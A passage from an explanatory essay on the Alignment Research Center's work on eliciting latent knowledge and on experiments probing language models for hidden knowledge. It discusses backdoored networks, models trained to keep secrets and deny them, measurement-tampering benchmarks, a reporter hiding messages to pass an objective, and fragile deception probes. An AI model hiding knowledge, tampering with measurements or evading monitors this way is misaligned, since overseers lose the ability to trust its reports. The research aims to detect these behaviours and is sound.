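In the clever defence, any explanation of the separate readings relies on the diamond being safe. Training has already forced the explanation to include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the readings, so the agreement is explained too. In the tampering, the explanation can include the robber's effects on the camera and the plate but leave out that one robber caused both. The agreement is then unexplained, and the method flags the scene.

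Christiano thought this looked plausible for the simple kinds of explanation ARC was working with. But it depends on details ARC hadn't settled, so ARC mostly set it aside until it had better explanations.

### Telling mechanisms apart, and finding them

All of this assumes that somebody can check whether an explanation applies to a new input. An old test for prime numbers illustrates why this might be hard. To test a number N, one picks a smaller number a, raises it to the power N − 1, and checks whether the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Every prime passes for every choice of a, by Fermat's little theorem. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a that shares no factor with it, because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

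A network that had learned this test from primes would accept 561 as prime, and Fermat's theorem would not explain why. Noticing this requires finding out that 561 isn't prime, which is what the test was for. In this case, the intermediate results reveal it. With a = 2, the quick way to compute the 560th power is repeated squaring, which passes through the 140th power. Divided by 561, that leaves a remainder of 67. The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1, but if N is prime, only the remainders 1 and N − 1 have squares that do so. ARC needs similar evidence to tell apart any two mechanisms inside a network, and there is no general argument that it exists.

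Finding the explanation may be harder still. Christiano wrote in 2022 that there was a good chance it wouldn't be possible, by this plan or any other. ARC's rough approach was to learn useful features of the activations and work backwards through the network from them. Christiano was still optimistic about the overall approach, partly because the known cases where the search fails looked like cases where no method could work. In those cases, gradient descent couldn't learn the honest reporter even with correct labels. A predictor as scrambled as the obfuscated simulators of the prize contest might be another such case, since it could have a short explanation that no feasible search would find.

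He said that if everything else worked, ARC would at least have reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem. I find this less comforting than he does, because the algorithmic problem might contain all of the original difficulty.

Christiano thought anomaly detection was a better target for experiments than ELK itself, because existing networks already provide hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK. His cleanest example was a network with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it output large numbers when the input contains a secret trigger. The defender sees the triggering input and has to recognise that the large number has a different cause from usual. Researchers have since run such experiments on language models, for example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025).

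### Coincidences without a reason

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan depends on there being a reason whenever a network behaves strikingly. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) quotes a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that supports this assumption, which is that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. In a certain sense, primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 more often than they leave 1, though one would expect the two to be equally common. Below 100, thirteen primes leave 3 and eleven leave 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic argument for why, but they can only prove the bias by assuming strong forms of the unproven Riemann hypothesis.

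In 2025, ARC turned a restricted version of the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These circuits turn different strings of bits into different strings of the same length, so one can always run them backwards. For a circuit C on strings of 3n bits, P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

This would be very unlikely to happen by chance in a random circuit. With n = 10, the strings have 30 bits, and 2²⁰ of them, or about a million, end in ten zeros. Each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none do is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

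The conjecture is that there exists a fast algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, and for which two things hold:

1. For every circuit with property P, there is a reasonably short π that makes V accept. (Short and fast mean that the length and the running time grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit.)
2. For 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice serves as the explanation, and V checks it. V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random circuits, so the advice need not be a proof. The conjecture would be far less believable if it required a proof, because most complexity theorists doubt that a short proof always exists when no input makes a circuit behave in a certain way.

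Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, explained which coincidences need a reason. About a thousand things can be described in 10 bits, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, around ten will happen by luck. The principle concerns coincidences that go well beyond what luck would produce in this way. He also said ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out not to be rare among random circuits, though he considered this very unlikely.

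*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, even a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) brought the conjecture closer to machine learning by proposing to replace its random circuits with wide neural networks with random weights. They showed that such networks give nearly independent outputs on different inputs if their activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero.

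A trained network is also a kind of outrageous coincidence, because a network with random weights almost never has a low loss. So a trained network's low loss ought to have an explanation. A proof of ARC's conjecture for circuits wouldn't establish this, and the conjecture doesn't address how long it would take to find π.

### Beating random samples

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also set itself a measurable target. Its *Competing with sampling* begins with a simple plan for making an AI model M safe. Trainers build a detector C that marks an output as 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, then train M to minimize the average of C. If catastrophes are very rare, random tests will hardly ever produce one, so the trainers can't measure the average.

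Suppose, though, that someone who understands the internals finds that C outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take around 10¹⁸ random tests, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

ARC calls its general hope the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an estimator that reads the weights and an explanation π, and is at least as good at estimating the network's average output as running the network on random inputs. More exactly, given a tolerance ε, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error has to satisfy

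(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

With ε = 0.01, the estimator is allowed as much time as 10,000 runs take. If the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the estimator is allowed an error of at most 0.005.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, which ARC can't yet define formally. Suppose π gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no explanation for why the other inputs would also give 1. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation to answer 1.

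The principle as stated has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the context, and judging the estimator by its average error over random contexts. π is usually too short to contain an answer for every context.

One variant of the principle also requires that finding π take no more than about as much computation as training the network. ARC imagines an algorithm that follows the training and builds up the explanation as the network develops. If this took as much computation as the training itself, the total would double, which fits the intent of the limits ARC set for a solution to ELK.

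Nobody would have to understand π. ARC expects that it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and wants an algorithm that can use it. Most interpretability researchers instead aim for a partial explanation that a person can understand.

Before 2025, ARC had already tried to estimate very rare outputs of networks, and found that methods that use the weights can beat naive sampling, according to the summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*. It then turned to simpler settings where it could hope to prove something:

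- **Random half-spaces.** Take several random planes through the centre of a ball, and ask what share of the directions lie on the chosen side of all of them. For two planes the default estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the arrows that mark the chosen sides are 60 degrees apart, the right answer is 1/3. ARC has a mechanistic algorithm for many planes in many dimensions that competes with sampling in theory and in practice.
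- **Wide networks with random weights.** ARC's algorithm carries averages and correlations forward from layer to layer, as in its 2022 proposal. How many activations it considers together depends on the time allowed. If each layer has 1,000 neurons and the budget is ten million runs, it can handle pairs, of which there are about a million, but not triples.
- **Networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last layer of weights is trained.** ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution.

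The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then improved on the result for random networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (an MLP is a plain network in which each layer feeds the next) presents estimates that are significantly better than those from sampling. ARC also showed that it can estimate the probability of rare outputs and train a network on such estimates instead of on samples. It has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the algorithms.

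These results cover only networks that have learned nothing or have learned only in their last layer. A random network has no representation of a diamond and no normal reason for predicting one, and ARC says it is a long way from training the most capable models this way. The presumption of independence should also work best on random networks. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, because they reuse the same weights, which lets more structure arise by chance.

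### What ARC is betting on in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to define a better loss. He says the plan rests on two bets.

One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, the result is surprising, but in essentially every such case people have eventually worked out why. Language models are the main exception so far. We can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can deduce that rate from its weights. ARC's hypothesis is that such a model differs from the billiard balls only in being more complicated.

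The other bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them, all by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and Christiano hopes that a similar search could find the explanations too. He gives this less than even odds.

Overall, he thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% estimate from 2021, which was the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists. The new figure also covers whether ARC finds its solution in time. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months, because its approach is now specific enough to be proved wrong.

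The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now focuses less on the SmartVault. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) notes that ARC's earlier public accounts leave out much of what it now considers central. Christiano still believes that explanations would let trainers define a loss in terms of what causes the footage, as he proposed in 2022. But ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he expects the real bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

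## What experiments on language models have tested

While ARC turned to explanations, other researchers tried to recover latent knowledge from real networks, mostly language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A language model learns many facts because they help it predict, but it also writes falsehoods, for instance when a falsehood is likely to come next in the text. Its activations may then contain the right answer while its output gives the wrong one.

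Recovering right answers isn't enough to show progress on ELK, because a human simulator also gives right answers whenever people are right. Three questions help to judge an experiment:

1. How did the researchers know the truth? They need an answer key to score a method, so they have to know things that nobody would know in the vault.
2. Would a human simulator have scored differently? It would only if the person it simulates gets some of the test questions wrong.
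3. Were the facts in human concepts? If so, the experiment gives no evidence about ontology mismatch.

### Truth directions without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a representation of truth without telling their method which statements are true. They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes these steps:

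1. Write out a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations. Subtract the average over all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply tell the two words apart.
3. Train a linear probe p that turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true.

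The loss for each question is

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always answers 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises a probe that gives neither version a low probability. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The loss can't determine whether a high p(x⁺) means "Yes" or "No", because swapping p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions.

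"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets of ordinary questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The averages exclude one model that had trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment so that they gave both answers equally often, was 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with the correct labels was 83.7% accurate. CCS did better than asking for four of the five models, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

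Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the models weren't misled, and correctly answered questions had much the same effect as wrongly answered ones, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar text rather than the wrong answers. The researchers didn't test a model that was trying to deceive anyone. A probe for what a well-informed person would answer would have scored as well as a probe for the truth.

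In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, where h is 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0, so the probe has the lowest possible loss.

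This doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters:

- **Random words.** They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Two simpler methods that also use no labels sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did CCS in a substantial number of its 50 runs from different random starts.
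- **A stated opinion.** The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and said at random that she thought the review positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's.
- **An implied opinion.** Alice sorted example texts by topic but got the ones about companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On a new text about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer. The two simpler methods usually still got the topic right.

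A feature for what somebody believes can pass the same consistency test as a feature for what is true, because a person who believes a statement usually disbelieves its negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods with more consistency requirements to have the same problem, because language models need features for what various groups believe to predict what those groups write. ARC raised a similar objection to consistency checks, since a person's beliefs about the vault are also consistent with each other.

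The evidence that the probes track beliefs is weaker than the proof. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the experiment with the stated opinion, a probe may only detect whether the last word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one in the opinion. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of their experiments, so the activations still encoded the truth.

### Wrong answers on cue

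Mallen and colleagues assumed that people can correctly label easy questions. They tested whether a probe trained on those questions would still identify the correct answers when the model gets harder ones wrong. They fine-tuned (further trained) eight language models separately on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and wrongly when it mentions "Bob".

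Bob's errors follow a rule. For example, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of the zero meridian, and he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, as in 24 + 31 = 65. The researchers ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty. Questions about cities, for instance, are harder when the city is small. They counted a quarter of the questions as easy and another quarter as hard.

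In the main test, they trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The score is the probability that the probe rates a random true case above a random false one (AUROC), so 0.5 is guessing. To express the result as a share of what was possible, they computed

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is 0.53, the average score on Bob's hard questions for a probe trained to give Bob's answers. A probe trained with correct labels averaged 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, which is the ceiling. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling. On questions no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. The share recovered also rose with the capability of the original model, which is encouraging if the trend holds for much stronger models.

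The probes depended on details:

- Late layers sometimes gave Bob's answer instead of the right one. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer whose probe was nearly as good as the best on the training questions.
- CCS recovered 54%. When it trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, which it can do because it needs no labels, it recovered only 15%.
- For one model, varied wording lowered the share that CCS recovered from 67% to about zero. For the best supervised probe, it fell only from 87% to 83%.

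They also tried a simple form of the anomaly detection that ARC had proposed. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, and flagged questions whose outputs lay far from it. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. A detector might do this by noticing the name "Bob", but this one did worse on the three datasets where the fine-tuned model behaved almost the same for both names, so it probably responds to more than the name. The detector measures statistical distance and doesn't use an explanation of the forecast, so it tests the goal of ARC's proposal but not its method.

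The experiment can distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the model's output or what the character Bob would say. A probe that tracked the beliefs of the people who label the training data would also have passed, because those people are right about the hard questions too.

### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets that come closer to ARC's problem. Each case has an input text, several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome, and the true answer about whether the outcome happened. In a trusted part of the data, the measurements always agree with the truth. In the rest, some cases are fake positives, where every measurement is positive but the outcome didn't happen. The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to determine from it whether the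 outcome happened, without using any true answers outside the trusted part.

One dataset is a Python version of ARC's vault, in which the vault is a list containing a diamond object. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code that can add, remove or replace things. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description. The researchers generated the code from 29 easy templates, which never lead to successful tampering, and 76 hard ones.

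The score is how often a method ranks a real positive above a fake one. A reporter that only predicts the measurements scores 0.5, since the measurements look the same in both cases. A human simulator is such a reporter if the person it simulates trusts the measurements, so the test distinguishes it from a translator.

Several of the techniques use the model's activations. One trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, because partly failed tampering produces such disagreement and the researchers hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model. Another trains a probe to recognise untrusted cases in general, on the assumption that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. A third removes from the activations whatever predicts that all measurements are positive, then trains on the trusted cases with what is left.

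| Dataset | How the researchers knew the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a Python vault | They ran the code | Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | They asked GPT-4 whether the AI would really meet the target | The probe for disagreeing measurements did best, but far from perfectly |
| Texts altered under certain conditions | They asked GPT-4 whether the last condition held | The same probe beat the baselines but was far from a probe trained on true answers |
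| Correctness of short programs | Reference solutions, some written by GPT-4 | No technique improved much on the baselines |

In their text, Roger and colleagues write that the four techniques tested on the diamond dataset didn't come close to matching a probe trained on the true answers, but in their summary of the datasets they write that the techniques did. On the stories, some probes trained on trusted cases scored significantly below 0.5, so they rated fake successes above real ones. The programs were hard because the model couldn't predict the test results well, so it may have had little knowledge to elicit.

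Tampering may be easier to catch in these datasets than in the vault. A person who reads the Python code carefully can work out whether the diamond is there, so the researchers imitate the ignorance of ARC's overseers by withholding the answers during training. In the difficult world of ARC's prize contest, undetectable tampering also need not resemble the clumsy kind, and if it didn't, the probe for disagreement would have little to learn from.

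### Models that keep secrets

Researchers have also trained models to hide a fact. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word didn't appear in the model's training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The researchers could uncover the word both by questioning the model cleverly and by reading its activations.

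A larger group that included Cywiński and Ryd then made the test harder in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They used three kinds of secret:

- a secret word, as before;
- an instruction encoded in the prompt, such as to reply in three sentences, which the model follows but never reveals;
- the user's gender, which the model takes into account when it gives advice but denies knowing.

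The researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat when training the first and third kinds of model. They hadn't done this in an earlier draft, and the training left traces in the activations that made the secret word unrealistically easy to read.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess each secret that another model was keeping. It saw a conversation and the output of one technique. The techniques that use activations included the logit lens, which shows what word the model would predict if its computation stopped at a middle layer, and sparse autoencoders. When the auditor saw ordinary conversations, both helped in most settings. The same techniques mostly didn't help when applied to a model without the secret, so the useful information came from the secret-keeping model.

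Questioning the model worked best. The auditor found the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time when the researchers started the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. Reading the model's activations helped less. Almost nothing worked on direct questions about the secret word, although asking for the word in another language raised the success rate.

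Cywiński and colleagues explain why the activations were less useful. A model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations at that point don't contain it. Burns and colleagues had already said that their method works only if the model actively evaluates whether a statement is true. The predictor in the vault example is a better test subject in this respect, since it has to use the fact about the diamond to forecast the footage.

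If the model is asked directly, a person would see only a denial, so a human simulator would fail. If the model gives hints, a person can guess the word from them alone, and so could a simulator. The secrets are also unusually well suited to questioning, because each is a word, an instruction or one of two genders, and the model can state it once something overcomes its training to withhold it. Cywiński and colleagues caution that secrets that arise over longer and more varied training may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to read.

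### Language models that answer questions about activations

In current research, the nearest thing to ARC's reporter is the activation oracle. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to accept another model's activations alongside a written question. The question contains placeholders, and the researchers add each activation vector v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

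h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The factor in front of v gives the added vector the same length as h, so vectors from different layers need no separate adjustment.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. It learned to answer questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone to adopt, to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is this statement true?", and to predict the words just before or after those that produced the activations. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end graphics chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. That is probably a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model, so an oracle could meet ARC's limit on computation.

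Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on the three kinds of secret-keeping models. Its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. It found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that reads activations. It found the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, it did at least as well as the best questioning method. On a fourth task, it matched the earlier interpretability tools at describing what fine-tuning had changed in a model, such as a new tendency to give risky financial advice.

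An oracle can score well without reading what the model knows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this risk text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and then answers from that text. Similarly, a human simulator uses the vault's latent state only to recover the observations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for this problem in several methods that describe activations in words. For some tasks, the descriptions added nothing to what the describing model could learn from the original text.

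The oracle can't recover the secret word or the user's gender through text inversion, because neither is in the text. Its successes on these are therefore better evidence that it reads something from the model, though 21% is a low score. The encoded instruction is a weaker test because the prompt contains it. Cywiński and colleagues found that the original model could already decode some such instructions, so an oracle made from a copy of that model might recover the prompt and then decode the instruction on its own.

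A wrong or missing answer is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether the activations represent a concept from whether the oracle can turn that representation into the intended answer. Oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so if an oracle didn't mention tampering, that would be weak evidence that none took place.

Researchers already ask oracles questions that the text doesn't answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to examine whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. The researchers read activations at three depths, ask the question with the two options in both orders because the oracle may favour the later one, and compare the scores it gives the two answers. This is useful for studying a model trained to have such beliefs. For an ordinary model,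 nobody has verified answers to check against, and the oracle's training can't have taught it which answer to give.

Another approach trains without questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, online summary, 2026). According to the paper's abstract, agents with this tool beat the baselines in an automated test where they had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

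Several winners of ARC's prize contest had proposed almost the same objective, and ARC replied that a reporter could meet it by hiding messages in its answers. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a true description, although the summary presents it as a sign that the explanation is real. The researchers also checked their audit findings with independent methods, which supports those findings better than the reconstruction alone.

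*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to act as the reporter, so it can use the model's own latent states. The paper cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can explain them. But the persona learns to report from examples that people have judged, so it could still learn to say what a person would believe instead of what the model knows.

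In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and others at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory about brains, in which a small part of what a brain processes becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this part with automatic processing. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring how an activation affects the model's later output, on average over many contexts.

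Such a tool could find a fact that a model is about to state, or could state but withholds. But the vault's owner may need facts it would miss. If the predictor has learned how a certain pattern of memory use corrupts the camera, but has never had a reason to talk about it, that knowledge may lie in the automatic part. A model may also be ready to say "the diamond is safe" because a person would believe it.

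### Probes for lies

Other researchers try to detect deception without recovering the hidden fact. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes an influential design in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to respond honestly or dishonestly to simple facts, then trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. In later tests, these probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive, so they may detect something as broad as the difference between factual and creative writing.

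*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs learn shortcuts and fail after trivial changes to the text. Adding just four writing styles to the training data produced probes that also worked on styles not in that data. But one kind of probe detected whether the prompt called for deception, not whether the model then deceived anyone. It could warn that a model has been instructed to deceive, but anyone who reads the instructions already knows that.

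*Telling FIBS* (2026) adds that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once, which is a reason to use more expressive probes and more varied training data. Its probes were highly effective on models with a hidden goal, where an earlier study had found probes ineffective. A single failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. However, control tasks show that a more expressive probe can more easily learn the task on its own.

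### How often reading beats asking

Comparisons between reading a model's activations and working with its text have had mixed results. *Telling FIBS* reviews these comparisons and reports that probes did as well as or better than text-based methods at predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its response would be unsafe, and at detecting dishonest answers to dangerous requests. But methods that read activations did not make an AI agent better at auditing other models.

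The result also depends on how hard the researchers tried to question the model. Burns and colleagues' method beat plain questions with a simple correction by four percentage points. Cywiński and colleagues tried several ways of getting a model to reveal its secret in words, and the best of these beat every activation-reading technique they tested. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle later matched it on two of three kinds of secret. These experiments therefore don't support a general claim that activations reveal more than questions do, at least for facts that the model can put into words.

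Reading a model's internals can be useful even when it is no more accurate than questioning the model. Mallen and colleagues point out that a second source of information helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose questioning and a probe each miss 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of cases, but if they miss the same cases, the probe adds nothing. The experiments mostly report average accuracy, which doesn't measure how much the errors overlap.

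Harder and unfamiliar cases usually lower the scores, by an amount that depends on the method. The best probe in the experiments with Alice and Bob dropped modestly, from 89% to 75% of the possible gain. The drop was nearly complete for CCS when the wording varied, and for deception probes when the text changed in trivial ways. The oracles are the main evidence that a method can hold up, since they worked on fine-tuned models after training only on ordinary ones. But researchers designed all of these shifts and could check them, and none involved searching through a million plans for one on which the reading fails.

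### Could the tests tell a translator from a simulator?

The table applies the three questions to the main experiments.

| Experiment | How the researchers knew the truth | Would a human simulator have scored differently? | Facts in human concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Answer keys for ordinary questions | No, a well-informed person would be right | Yes |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Answer keys, with words and opinions added at random | Yes, if it simulates Alice | Yes |
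| Mallen and colleagues | Answer keys, with a chosen rule for the errors | Yes if it simulates Bob, no if it simulates a competent labeller | Yes |
| Roger and colleagues | Running the code, reference solutions, or GPT-4's judgement | Yes if the person trusts the measurements, no if they understand the input | Yes |
| Cywiński and colleagues | They trained the secret into the model | Yes when the model only denies, less so when it gives hints | Yes |
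| Karvonen and colleagues | The same secrets | Yes for the word and the gender, unclear for the encoded instruction | Yes |

The answers to the second question depend on what the simulator imitates. In most of these experiments, a method can go wrong by copying a character or a set of sensors, and the better methods avoided this to some extent. A simulator of a capable person with every aid the trainers can provide is harder to rule out. That person would get nearly all of the test questions right, so a high score rules out only cruder simulators.

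The last column has the same answer in every row because researchers can only write an answer key in concepts they have. They could get around this by using labellers who have fewer concepts than they do. Mallen and colleagues relate their design to the existing method of sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts then check the result. A version for ontology mismatch might use a model that predicts chemical reactions, labellers who know only everyday words for substances, and chemists who judge whether the reporter's everyday answers are true. This would at least test translation between two sets of concepts, though both would still be human.

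*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method that directly addresses ARC's distinction between a reporter that translates and one that simulates. During training, developers tell the model how good its evaluator is, on a scale from weak to strong, and it learns to respond accordingly. In use, they tell it that the evaluator is ideal, hoping it will then use everything it knows.

This resembles the contest entries that relied on increasingly careful judges, so the model may likewise learn only to answer as a judge slightly better than the best one in training would. To test whether the new method avoids this, researchers would need questions that the best judge in training gets wrong and the model gets right.
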